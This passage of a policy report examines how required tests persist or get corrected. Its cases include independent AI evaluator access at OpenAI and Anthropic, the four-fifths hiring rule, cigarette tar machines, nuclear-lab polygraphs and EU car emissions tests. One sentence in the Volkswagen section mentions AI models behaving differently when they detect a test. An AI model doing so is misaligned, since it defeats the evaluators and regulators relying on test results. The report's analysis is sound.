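| Other limits on publishing | No company veto | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally | Nothing based on staff conversations unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
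| Can the evaluator discuss redactions? | Yes, and whether they were justified | Yes, if they meaningfully affected its conclusions | Yes, including how they affect its conclusions |

The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious gap, because a company's most capable model is often one it hasn't released. Transluce will give an unredacted report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside management will see those results. Transluce will also publish which requests for access OpenAI declined. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the terms fall short of Altman's promise.

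Anthropic's written terms are more generous, but the first results show that even narrow redactions can remove a lot. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Earlier in the year, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had found that little information important to its conclusions was redacted.

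A committee of the British House of Commons then asked for the full text. Pip White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, declined on 4 December, saying that the information was commercially sensitive and could help other AI developers move faster. White accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), asked the same day for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne's request seems reasonable, since the risk of helping competitors is a much weaker reason to withhold the evidence from a committee that can read it in private than to withhold it from the public.

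Unlike the auditors in Gujarat, METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it access and free use of their models, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Transluce isn't taking payment from OpenAI for its pilot either. But these evaluators can't study a company's internal models without its permission, and the company can decline to invite them back, much as a factory in Gujarat could decline to renew its auditor's contract.

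Other evaluators have closer commercial ties. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. It also acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation. Accenture earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI, so a finding that made those customers nervous could reduce its sales. The main audience for Goodfire's work at OpenAI is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement closely resembles contract work.

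So far there is little evidence that these ties have changed any findings. METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It accepted that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An evaluator worried about being invited back might have left that out. The projects at OpenAI had barely started by early December, so nobody can judge them yet.

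A government body could copy the Gujarat experiment more closely by choosing evaluators at random from a qualified list and having a second team repeat part of each assessment with the same access. If the two teams often disagreed, that would show that the conclusions depend heavily on who does the work. If they agreed, a regulator would have more reason to trust their honesty and care, but would still need to track the models after release to find out whether the assessments predict anything.

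## How an early test becomes hard to replace

California kept its open-flame test for furniture foam for almost forty years, and the makers of flame retardants fought hard to keep it. But a weak test can also last without a lobby, through what economists call lock-in. Once many people have built their work around a method, each of them may be worse off if they switch alone, even if a better method exists.

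### Keyboards, and how laws differ

The usual example is the typewriter keyboard. The economic historian Paul David argued in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) that the QWERTY layout became standard in the late nineteenth century for temporary reasons and remained standard even after a faster layout, Dvorak, was available. Typists learned QWERTY because offices owned QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew the layout.

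Brian Arthur turned the idea into a model in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Suppose firms choose one after another between methods A and B. Half of them initially value A at 10 and B at 8, and the other half value B at 10 and A at 8. Each earlier adopter of a method adds 0.1 to its value, because there are more trained people and better software. Once B leads by more than 20 adopters, even firms that initially preferred A will choose B, so B's lead can only grow. If A later improves by 5 points, every new firm will still choose B as long as B leads by more than 70.

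When firms arrive in random order, one method eventually wins, but it may not be the better one. Whether this happened with keyboards is disputed. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis found in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that the best-known evidence for Dvorak's layout came from a badly controlled US Navy study, and that a government experiment in 1956 found no advantage in retraining typists to use it. Similarly, yearly penetration tests have been compulsory for two decades, but their survival isn't evidence that another interval would work better.

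The theory also fits legal requirements badly in one important respect. Arthur's firms stay with B because nobody can make them all switch together, but a legislature can require everyone to switch at once. Sweden, for example, moved its traffic from the left side of the road to the right on a single morning in 1967. So if a bad test stays in a statute, we have to explain why the people who could replace it for everyone haven't done so.

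Lock-in is also worse for tests than for keyboards. As more companies use a test, they change their products to suit it, which can make the test less valid, whereas a keyboard doesn't become slower as more people use it.

### What holds a required test in place

Test results are more useful when they can be compared with earlier ones. If a regulator changes the method and the average score rises from 70 to 78, nobody can tell how much of the rise came from better products. The regulator can find out by running both methods side by side for a while. The US government's national school assessment has done something like this for decades, with one version that stays close to its 1970s form and another that follows the modern curriculum. But running both means paying for two tests, and an agency with a small budget may prefer to keep the old one.

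Companies also design products to pass the existing test. A furniture maker that had set up its supply of treated foam to meet California's test had a reason to want the test kept, even if it had never asked for it. Products that passed the old test might fail a new one, and the firms that would do well under the new test may not exist yet to argue for it.

Following an official method can protect a company in court, while voluntarily using a better one may increase its legal risk. Suppose a New York employer calculates its impact ratios at the median, as the city requires, and also at the cut-off it actually uses. If the extra ratios are bad, a rejected applicant's lawyer could use them as evidence. A cautious legal department will probably advise the employer to do only the required calculation.

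Equipment and training that a laboratory has already paid for make the old test cheaper to keep running, although that money is gone either way and so isn't a reason to keep a bad test. If the old machine costs €100 per test and a better one costs €1 million to buy and €80 per test, the laboratory has to run 50,000 tests before the purchase pays off. Experienced testers also have a reason to resist a new method, because it would put them level with beginners.

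Later laws copy earlier ones, and the copies can outlast the original. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces the federal ban on job discrimination, has long required large employers to report their workers' sex, race and ethnicity on a form called the EEO-1. California's pay reporting rules and a new Massachusetts law largely build on the form's categories, according to the law firm Jackson Lewis. New York City's hiring law goes further by citing the federal reporting rule itself to define the groups an auditor must compare.

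The EEOC's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* (2026) announces a plan to rescind that rule, calling the reports expensive and of limited practical use. If the commission rescinds it, New York's law will refer to a requirement that no longer exists, and someone will have to decide how to interpret the reference.

A law can also freeze a method by naming a particular edition of a standard. When a US federal agency incorporates a private standard into its regulations, it has to specify the edition, and a later one has no legal effect until the agency goes through the approval process again. This stops private bodies from changing federal law the way the card industry can change Nevada's. But agencies are often slow to update these references, so a company may have to follow an edition that the standards body has abandoned.

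### Where the four-fifths rule came from

In 1971 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Griggs v. Duke Power* that an employment test that excluded far more Black applicants than white ones could be illegal unless it was related to the job. Officials then needed a way to decide which gaps in pass rates were large enough to pursue. California's Fair Employment Practice Commission assembled a panel of 32 professionals to advise it on employment tests, whose work led to state guidelines in 1972.

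In *Adverse Impact and Test Validation*, Dan Biddle, a consultant on hiring tests, recounts the discussion as a panel member remembered it. Many of those involved wanted a test of statistical significance, but they didn't expect the state's enforcement staff to be able to calculate one, so they settled for a simple ratio of selection rates. One camp wanted the threshold at 70% and another wanted 90%, so they chose 80% as a compromise, without deriving it from data on discrimination.

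Four federal agencies adopted the same threshold in the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. An employer with an impact ratio below 0.8 generally had to change its selection procedure or produce evidence that it was valid, for instance by showing that people with higher scores did the job better. The ratio was meant to determine when an employer needed that evidence, not whether the procedure was valid.

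### What the ratio gets wrong

The rule doesn't account for how many people the employer considered, so an employer can fail by chance or pass despite a large gap that clearly isn't due to chance.

| | Small employer | Large employer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selected from group A | 10 of 20 | 5,000 of 10,000 |
| Selected from group B | 7 of 20 | 4,100 of 10,000 |
| Impact ratio | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Result under the four-fifths rule | Fails | Passes |
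| Gap divided by its standard error | 0.96 | 12.8 |
| 95% confidence interval for the ratio | 0.33 to 1.47 | 0.80 to 0.85 |

The standard error here is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂), where *p* is the selection rate for both groups together and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of applicants. For the small employer, *p* is 17/40, so the standard error is about 16 percentage points, slightly more than the observed gap of 15 points. If the employer treated the groups identically, a gap at least this large would appear about half the time (52%, by Fisher's exact test).

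An employer that tossed a fair coin for every applicant, with 20 applicants in each group, would fail the four-fifths rule 46% of the time. The large employer passes the rule, even though chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference between its two groups. Group B would have had 900 more successful applicants if its members had succeeded at group A's rate.

The result also depends on whether we count acceptances or rejections. If an employer accepts 98% of one group and 90% of another, the acceptance rates look similar, with a ratio of 0.92, but people in the second group are five times as likely to be rejected.

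With a million applicants, even a trivial gap becomes statistically significant, so a significance test alone wouldn't solve the problem. The confidence interval in the table is more useful because it shows how large the gap might be and how certain we are about it.

The Guidelines address much of this. They allow agencies to disregard a low ratio that rests on small numbers, and to act on a smaller gap that is significant in both statistical and practical terms. Judges weren't bound by the rule either. The Supreme Court used standard deviations to assess a hiring gap in 1977, and in 1988 four of its justices noted that the four-fifths rule had been criticized on technical grounds and had served the courts only as a rule of thumb.

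The rule became more rigid when computer scientists adopted it. Michael Feldman and colleagues turned the 80% threshold into a formal definition for algorithms in *Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact* (2015), and IBM included the ratio in AI Fairness 360, a free toolkit released in 2018. A program can calculate the ratio from two columns of data, but assessing validity would require records of job performance, which most developers don't have. Elizabeth Watkins, Michael McKenna and Jiahao Chen objected in *The Four-Fifths Rule Is Not Disparate Impact* (2022) that this approach reduces a legal inquiry with several stages to its first calculation.

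New York's bias audits use the ratio without the threshold and have the same limitation.

### The move to withdraw the Guidelines

On 9 June 2026 the US Justice Department concluded that the EEOC's Guidelines were unlawful. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a formal opinion that the commission's chair had requested, gives the reasons. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans job discrimination. The department presented the opinion as a step towards carrying out an executive order against disparate-impact liability, which can make an employer liable, without proof of intent, for a practice that disadvantages one group.

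The main objection is constitutional. If unequal results alone can make an employer liable, the employer has a reason to watch the race of the people it selects and adjust its decisions. The opinion cites the fire department in New Haven, Connecticut, which discarded the results of a promotion exam after white firefighters did better than others. The Office of Legal Counsel would allow liability only where the circumstances suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination.

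The opinion also objects to the evidence that the Guidelines require from employers. They list 34 pieces of documentation as essential for a study comparing test scores with job performance. The opinion would instead have everyone presume that aptitude tests, SAT scores and background checks are related to the job. An employer could be liable only for a practice with no plausible connection to the work, and the person challenging it would also have to identify an equally effective alternative that caused less disparity.

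One part of the opinion comes close to an argument about validity. The office reads the law as being about intent and argues that almost every hiring practice has some adverse effect on some group, which would make a gap in results a poor measure of what the law forbids. But the opinion includes no data on how often such gaps come from discrimination, and it doesn't discuss the four-fifths rule or its statistical errors.

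Michael McDaniel, Sven Kepes and George Banks had already made a better scientific case against the Guidelines in *The Uniform Guidelines Are a Detriment to the Field of Personnel Selection* (2011). The Guidelines reflect a belief, common in the 1970s, that a test might predict performance at one employer but not in the same job at another. Later researchers pooled many studies and found that much of this apparent variation came from small samples. Psychologists also stopped treating criterion, content and construct validity as three separate kinds, but the Guidelines kept separate requirements for each. These were reasons to rewrite the rules on validation. The opinion instead excuses most employers from validation altogether, which would leave less evidence about what hiring tests measure.

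The withdrawal was still incomplete in the autumn of 2026. According to the National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the commission split it in two. It planned to finalise the withdrawal of the interpretive guidelines in November, effective January 2027, and had not opened that part to public comment. Withdrawing the record-keeping requirements needs a separate proposal and a comment period. The commission probably split the withdrawal because Title VII lets it make binding rules only on procedure, record keeping and reporting, so it can withdraw its interpretations with less formality.

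By October the commission had sent the rescission to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The Guidelines stay in place until a final rule takes effect, and the commission says in its summary that its withdrawal wouldn't change how other agencies interpret them.

One of those agencies, the federal government's personnel office (OPM), has already removed references to the Guidelines from its own hiring regulations, effective 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. OPM still requires federal hiring procedures to be job-related, professionally developed and based on a sound analysis of the job. The change is more modest than the opinion's presumption in favour of employers' tests.

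Private employers have less freedom to change course. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) points out that the opinion lacks the force of law, so workers can still sue over disparate impact. Congress wrote these claims into the statute in 1991, and only Congress or the courts can remove them. SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* notes that employers have used the Guidelines for decades to defend their hiring tests. Withdrawing the Guidelines would take away the official method for defending those tests but leave employers open to the same lawsuits.

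The National Law Review advises employers to keep collecting data and validation records. Judges may continue to find the old principles persuasive, and a later administration could restore the Guidelines after a company had paid to dismantle its system. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* adds that some state laws may still require data on race and sex. The four-fifths calculation will probably remain common for years after the federal government stops endorsing it.

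### The machine that smoked cigarettes

In 1967 the US Federal Trade Commission began publishing the tar and nicotine yields of cigarettes. A machine took a two-second, 35-millilitre puff once a minute until the cigarette had burned down to a set length. A pad caught the particles in the smoke. Technicians weighed them, subtracted the water and nicotine, and counted the rest as tar.

The puff settings came from a 1936 paper by chemists at the American Tobacco Company. The machine was supposed to let smokers compare brands under identical conditions, and it was highly reliable for that purpose. The commission explained from the start that the machine didn't show how much tar a person would inhale.

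The tar test may have had some predictive validity at first. *Cigarette Tar Yields in Relation to Mortality from Lung Cancer* (Jeffrey Harris and colleagues, 2004) followed more than 900,000 American adults, using data from the 1980s. Smokers of unfiltered cigarettes with at least 22 milligrams of tar died of lung cancer more often than smokers of medium-tar filter cigarettes. But the study found no difference in risk between medium, low and very low tar brands, the brands a worried smoker was most likely to compare.

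Vent holes are a large part of the explanation. Manufacturers put rings of tiny holes in cigarette filters to let in air, which diluted the smoke in each puff. The testing machine left the holes open, but smokers often covered some with their lips or fingers without noticing. They also took bigger or more frequent puffs to get the nicotine they were used to, which researchers call compensation.

Canada's health department introduced a more intense method, in which the machine takes a 55-millilitre puff twice a minute with all the ventilation holes blocked. The choice of method matters a great deal because it determines how much the machine draws in, which here is 110 millilitres a minute.

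| Share of each puff that is air from the vents | Undiluted smoke per minute, 1967 method | Undiluted smoke per minute, intense method | Intense result relative to 1967 result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35 ml | 110 ml | 3 times |
| 60% | 14 ml | 110 ml | 8 times |
| 90% | 3.5 ml | 110 ml | 31 times |

The third cigarette appears ten times as clean as the first under the 1967 method, but the amount of smoke measured is the same for both under the intense method. Real differences per cigarette are smaller than they appear in the last column, because a cigarette burns down sooner when the machine puffs harder.

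The average tar yield of cigarettes sold in the United States fell from about 22 milligrams in 1968 to 12 in 1998. *Risks Associated with Smoking Cigarettes with Low Machine-Measured Yields of Tar and Nicotine*, a review published by the National Cancer Institute in 2001, found no convincing evidence that fifty years of changes in cigarette design had benefited public health. It also concluded that the official yields gave smokers no meaningful information about how much tar they would get, or about which brand would give them less, which was the comparison the test was designed to make.

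The Federal Trade Commission had known about the problem for years. In 1997 it proposed adding a second, more intense measurement but never adopted it. In November 2008 it withdrew its 1966 guidance, which had allowed companies to advertise yields measured by this kind of machine. That was 41 years after the first official tests and seven years after the National Cancer Institute's review.

Cigarette companies had meanwhile used the test to defend themselves in court. When smokers in Maine sued Philip Morris over its "light" cigarettes, the company argued that the commission's long acceptance of tar figures barred the claim. The Supreme Court rejected that argument five to four, three weeks after the commission had withdrawn its guidance. In 2006, a federal judge had found that the major manufacturers knew about compensation and had deceived smokers about it.

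### Why the method remains in EU law

The European Union still uses nearly the same settings, which are set out in standards from the international body ISO. Its 2014 directive on tobacco products requires laboratories to follow those standards and limits cigarettes to 10 milligrams of tar, 1 milligram of nicotine and 10 milligrams of carbon monoxide. The directive also forbids manufacturers to print these yields on the packet, because EU legislators considered the figures misleading to smokers about the harm.

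The directive doesn't specify an edition, so laboratories can follow ISO's revisions of the standards it names. That hasn't changed the required method much, because ISO published its intense method in 2018 as a separate standard with its own number. The European Commission can adapt the measurement method to scientific developments without proposing a new directive, so the wording of the reference can't fully explain why the old method remains.

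The limit itself is a more likely obstacle. In 2018 RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, tested 100 brands with an intense method and found 2 to 26 times as much tar as the manufacturers had reported from the ISO test. Almost all exceeded the legal limits when measured this way. If the EU changed the method and kept the 10-milligram limit, it would ban nearly every cigarette. If it raised the limit to fit the new measurements, it would appear to be allowing more tar. Either decision would be much harder to defend politically than a technical correction.

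The intense method wouldn't settle whether the test is valid either. Few smokers block every vent hole on every puff, and no single machine setting can represent both a light smoker and a heavy one. But the method does remove the advantage that companies gained from the vents.

A Dutch foundation that campaigns against youth smoking asked the authorities to withdraw from sale any cigarettes that exceeded the limits when people smoked them as intended. Other organisations and the city of Amsterdam joined the case, which reached the EU's Court of Justice. In February 2022 the court upheld the directive's reference to the ISO method. It held that the standards bound manufacturers, who could obtain them, but couldn't bind the general public because the EU had not published them in its Official Journal.

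The court said that if the Dutch judges found the method couldn't be enforced against the campaigners, the authorities would need one suitable for measuring what a cigarette releases in its intended use. But it would not use the RIVM measurements to decide whether the directive was valid. It judges a law's validity by the information available when the legislature adopted it, and RIVM published its results four years later.

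## How required tests are corrected or withdrawn

Officials sometimes change a required test after someone compares its results with reality. The US Department of Energy narrowed its lie-detector screening in 2006, seven years after Congress made it compulsory. The European Union began replacing its laboratory test for cars in 2017, when new cars were using over a third more fuel on the road than in the test.

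### Lie detectors at the nuclear laboratories

A polygraph records a person's breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and sweating while an examiner asks yes-or-no questions. If the person reacts more strongly to the important questions than to control questions, the examiner infers that the person is lying. In a criminal investigation, the important questions are about a particular event. Screening has no such event, so the examiner asks broader questions, such as whether an employee has ever revealed classified information to an unauthorised person. An honest employee may not be sure of the answer.

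The Department of Energy, which owns the US nuclear weapons laboratories, first used polygraphs for screening in March 1999, after intelligence reports suggested that China had stolen weapons secrets. It tested about 800 people. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*, Congress made the screening compulsory that autumn and extended it to about 13,000 people. The energy secretary, Bill Richardson, replied that testing 800 would be enough, but Congress added another group in 2000. The rules could have covered more than 20,000 people, according to a later estimate.

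In November 2000 the department commissioned a review of the science from the National Academy of Sciences. A year later Congress ordered the department to replace its rules, taking the review into account, and to propose the new ones within six months of receiving it.

The review, the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), used 57 studies to estimate accuracy. All of them tested people about specific incidents, typically mock crimes, because a researcher who stages a theft knows who is lying. The committee concluded that such tests can tell lies from truth "at rates well above chance, though well below perfection", at least among people who haven't trained to beat them. It expected screening to be less accurate but had almost no direct evidence, because researchers couldn't establish which of the people screened were undetected spies.

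### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The committee illustrated the problem with an imaginary workforce of 10,000 people, including 10 spies. It assumed a test more accurate than the research supported, scoring 0.90 on an index where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. An examiner can set such a test to fail people after fairly mild reactions or only after very strong ones.

| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
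| --- | --- | --- |
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Chance that someone who fails is a spy | 0.5% | 4.9% |

The sensitive setting catches most spies, but it also wrongly fails 16% of loyal employees. Because there are 999 loyal employees for every spy, only about one in 200 people who fail is a spy.

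The share of guilty people among those tested is called the base rate, and when it is higher, a failed result on the same test is much more likely to be correct. If police tested 10,000 suspects, half of them guilty, the sensitive setting would fail 4,000 guilty people and about 800 innocent ones, so 83% of those who failed would be guilty. The committee made up the figure of 10 spies, but even with 100, about 95% of the people who failed would be loyal.

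The strict setting classifies more than 99.5% of people correctly, but an agency that passed everyone without testing them would classify about 99.9% correctly. Passing at the strict setting lowers the chance that an employee is a spy only from 10 in 10,000 to about 8 in 10,000. The department's real programme also failed few people, and the committee warned that such programmes would detect only a small proportion of serious violators who didn't confess.

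Doctors sometimes screen for rare diseases with imperfect tests, but they can follow a positive result with a more accurate test. The committee found no such follow-up for the polygraph. An investigator who needed two weeks to check each of the 1,606 people who failed at the sensitive setting would take more than 60 years to check them all, and might still not recognise the eight spies.

### Why the department kept the test at first

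The committee concluded that the polygraph wasn't accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on it for screening. In April 2003 the Department of Energy proposed to keep its polygraph rules anyway. The department's *DOE Issues Notice Of Proposed Rulemaking On Polygraph Use* (2003) attributes the decision to the energy secretary, Spencer Abraham, who cited the national security environment, military operations in Iraq and the war on terrorism. He said the department had to "use the best tools available".

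A war may make catching a spy more valuable, but it doesn't make the polygraph better at catching one. The committee agreed that no alternative had yet outperformed the polygraph, but the department could have spent the money on ordinary background investigations instead.

Abraham also argued that the department used a failed test only to start an investigation, as the committee had advised. This was a selective reading, because the committee's advice applied only "if polygraph screening is to be used at all".

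The Department of Energy made a better case in its revised proposal, *Counterintelligence Evaluation Regulations* (2005). It accepted many of the concerns about the polygraph's validity and admitted that it didn't know the ratio of true to false alarms, but argued that the test was still useful. Other agencies had caught job applicants sent by foreign governments, and employees had admitted to passing on secrets or planning to. The committee had also thought that polygraphs could deter spies and prompt confessions. But a list of admissions doesn't show how many spies passed, or how many people would have confessed in an ordinary interview.

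These benefits also depend on people believing that the polygraph works, so an agency has a reason not to publicize how often it fails. But the committee also worried that officials who trusted the polygraph too much would relax other precautions.

Most public comments on the 2003 proposal were critical, and some laboratory managers feared that the tests would hurt morale and recruitment. Senators Pete Domenici and Jeff Bingaman, the senior Republican and Democrat on the committee that oversees the department, also objected. In September 2003 the deputy secretary told Congress that he had recommended cutting the number of people subject to screening to about 4,500.

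The Department of Energy's final rule, *Counterintelligence Evaluation Regulations* (2006), went further and ended routine screening. An employee now takes the test only if a background evaluation raises concerns about foreign ties, another agency requires it, the employee is selected at random, or there is a specific incident to investigate. The department expected to test 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2006 and 2007.

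The department now used the polygraph partly on people whom other evidence had already singled out, which raises the base rate, though the test was no more accurate than before. If a background check picked out 100 people, including five spies, the sensitive setting would fail four of the spies and about 15 loyal employees, a far better ratio than 8 to 1,598. Random tests don't have this advantage, but the department kept them for deterrence. It also said it couldn't abandon the polygraph altogether because Congress had asked for a new polygraph programme. The rule was still in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, in August 2026.

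### How the car test drifted from the road

In the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), a car on rollers followed a fixed pattern of speeds for about 20 minutes. In 2009, the EU adopted limits on the average carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions of each carmaker's new cars, and used this test to check compliance. A car's CO2 emissions are proportional to the fuel it burns, so the test also produced the official fuel consumption figures that buyers saw. *From Laboratory to Road* (2014), a report by the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, points out that the NEDC's designers had not originally meant it to measure average fuel consumption or CO2.

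Outsiders could check the test results without the carmakers' permission. Drivers record their mileage and fuel use on the German website Spritmonitor. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) puts the gap between road and test emissions at 4% for cars registered in 2001 and around 37% for cars registered in 2016. Spritmonitor's users are volunteers and may not be typical drivers, but the group would have had to change a great deal over that period to explain the growth in the gap.

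Because the gap between official and on-road emissions grew, regulators could not correct for it by adding a fixed percentage to every result, and carmakers could meet stricter limits partly through reductions that appeared only in tests. The ICCT (2024) estimates that the official emissions of new combustion and hybrid cars fell by 19.5% between 2009 and 2022, while their emissions on the road fell by only 5.8%.

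Much of this seems to have been legal. The 2014 report described carmakers as apparently taking advantage of flexibility that the NEDC allowed. *Fuel consumption and CO2 emissions from passenger cars in Europe* also lists driving style, traffic, rain, side winds and hills as reasons cars use more fuel on the road. These factors help explain why there was a gap, but hills and rainfall changed too little between 2001 and 2016 to explain why it widened.

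The gap grew more slowly in the United States and Japan, according to the ICCT (2017). One of its researchers, Uwe Tietge, credited the American practice of independently testing cars already in use. That explanation is plausible, though the countries differ in many other ways.

### What the diesel scandal added

In September 2015 US regulators announced that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that detected the laboratory test and ran the pollution controls fully only during it. The cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides on the road, which researchers had noticed by driving them with measuring equipment on board. AI testers face a similar problem when a model behaves differently because it detects signs of a test, although Volkswagen's engineers programmed the behaviour deliberately.

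The software concerned nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, rather than fuel use. Clean Energy Wire (2024) describes the EU's new fuel test as following the scandal, but the ICCT was already discussing that test in 2014. The scandal probably made it harder for governments to delay the change. It also strengthened the case for on-road tests of nitrogen oxides, which the EU had been preparing and which became compulsory for new models in September 2017. At first, these tests allowed a car to emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit.

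The new laboratory test, the Worldwide harmonised Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), applied to new models from the same month and to all new cars a year later. It is longer than the NEDC and includes faster driving. Since 2021 the EU has also required new cars to carry meters that record distance and fuel use. Carmakers and national authorities report the readings to the European Environment Agency, whose latest dataset covers 9.9 million cars and vans.

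The European Commission's *Commission report under Article 12(3) of Regulation (EU) 2019/631* (2024) gave the first official results. Petrol and diesel cars registered in 2021 emitted on average 21% more CO2 on the road than in the test. The Commission concluded that the new test had about halved the gap, as the ICCT had predicted in 2015. But the readings covered only 7% of that year's cars, and the cars covered were heavier than average. Díaz and colleagues used data on about 8 million cars, excluding plug-in hybrids, and found a gap of 18% for cars registered in 2021 and 19% for those registered in 2023.

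An earlier ICCT study, based on Spritmonitor data, found a gap of 14% for 2022. The carmakers' association, ACEA, objected in Euractiv's *Car emissions 14% higher than advertised by manufacturers, study finds* that these data weren't fully representative and that the on-board meters were the only official source. The meters have since shown a larger gap than the Spritmonitor data did, though that gap has grown slowly. The Government of the Netherlands' *Real world fuel consumption and energy consumption of passenger cars* (2025), which uses fuel-card records, also reports that the gap for petrol and diesel cars has been growing again since 2022.

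### The correction for plug-in hybrids

The new test is much worse for plug-in hybrids, which can run on a battery or on fuel. The laboratory measures both modes, and regulators combine the results using a "utility factor", the share of driving they assume is electric. *Good on Paper*, by the pseudonymous analyst LeRaffl (2026), gives the example of a car that emits almost no CO2 on its battery and 160 grams per kilometre on petrol. Its official figure is 40 grams if regulators assume that 75% of driving is electric, and 120 grams if they assume 25%.

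Drivers use the battery much less than regulators assumed. According to T&E's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*, plug-in hybrids registered in 2024 emitted 145 grams per kilometre on the road and 24 in official tests. T&E campaigns for stricter rules, but it took these figures from EU data. In the Commission's figures for 2021, road emissions were only 3.5 times the official value.

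In 2023, the Commission had already adopted a correction that would lower the utility factor in two steps. The second was due to start on 29 November 2026. The day before, the Commission proposed postponing the second step until 2030 for plug-in hybrids with a long electric range, Potter reports in *EU Freezes Tougher Plug-In Hybrid Emissions Rules Until 2030*. After that, the calculation for these cars would use real driving data. Rhein-Zeitung's *EU-Kommission will mehr Zeit für Plug-in-Hybrid-Hersteller* (2026) also reports the proposed delay. LeRaffl says a committee of member states will vote on the proposal on 8 December.

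The Commission said it wanted to maintain "continuity and consistency" and reduce paperwork. Carmakers had lobbied against the correction, according to T&E. They have a lot of money at stake, because a company over its limit pays €95 per excess gram for every car it registered that year. A company that exceeds its limit by 5 grams and registers a million cars owes €475 million.

Long-range models could arguably be treated differently, because the average of 145 grams includes cars with smaller batteries and so doesn't show how people drive the newer ones. But the Commission could check the meter data before deciding, and the overall gap has widened every year since the measurements began.

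### What made officials act

| | Polygraph screening | NEDC | Utility factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who had outside evidence? | A scientific committee, mainly from mock crimes | Drivers, fuel-card firms and researchers | Carmakers and national authorities, which must report it |
| Who could change the rule? | The department, within limits set by Congress | The Commission and member states | The Commission and member states |
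| How long did it take? | Four years from the review to the final rule | Five years from the ICCT's first report in 2012 to the new test | Two years from the rule to the first step in 2025; the second may wait until 2030 |
| What replaced it? | The same test for fewer people | A new laboratory test, on-road tests and meters in cars | A lower assumed share of electric driving |

The Department of Energy had much weaker evidence than the EU, and no record of what employees did after passing the test. But Congress had set it a deadline, two influential senators were pressing it, and it needed to keep its scientists. Evidence alone can take far longer to have an effect, as it did with the cigarette test that the US government endorsed for 41 years.

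A scandal can speed up changes to a required test, but it doesn't always lead to a better one. The suspected theft of nuclear secrets led Congress to require more polygraphs, while Volkswagen's fraud strengthened the case for testing cars on the road. California revised its furniture test soon after a newspaper series, but long after government scientists had found the flaw.

Governments also drop testing requirements for reasons unrelated to whether the test works. President Trump revoked the 2023 order on AI on his first day back in office, and the planned withdrawal of the US hiring guidelines rests mainly on a constitutional argument. Better evidence for red teaming or the four-fifths rule would probably not have changed either decision. By contrast, the Department of Energy would have had much less reason to narrow its polygraph screening if the review had found that polygraphs produced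 few false alarms.

By the same standard, Abraham's decision to keep the polygraph in 2003 was mostly political, and so is the delay for plug-in hybrids. A government may reasonably decide that a duty costs too much, even if the test is good. But the next legislature can't learn from a political decision whether the test works, and a later government can bring the test back with the same faults.

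The EU is trying to make some corrections more automatic. Its 2019 law on car emissions requires the Commission to assess by the end of 2026 whether it could adjust each carmaker's results from 2030 to stop the gap between official and real-world emissions from growing. The Commission already corrects some results. A decision by the European Commission (2026) applied a deviation found in the official CO2 values of one group of cars to every car in that group registered in 2024.

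Suppose a carmaker's official average is 100 grams and its gap grows from 18% to 22%. A proportional adjustment would raise the official figure to 100 × 1.22 / 1.18, or about 103.4 grams. If the company was exactly at its limit and registered a million cars, it would owe more than €300 million, so it would have a strong reason to dispute both the formula and the data.

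## What happens when the law demands proof first

The US Congress and the EU both made tests compulsory and found out later how badly the results matched reality. A legislature can try to avoid this by accepting only tests that scientists have already validated. Congress did this in 1996 for chemicals that interfere with hormones, and no company received an order to run the tests until 13 years later.

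### Thirteen years to the first test order

Endocrine disruptors are chemicals that mimic, block or otherwise disturb hormones. In the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996, Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to screen all pesticides for such effects in people. The agency had to use "appropriate validated test systems and other scientifically relevant information", according to *Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program*, a timeline by the animal rights group PETA. The EPA had two years to develop the programme and three to start it.

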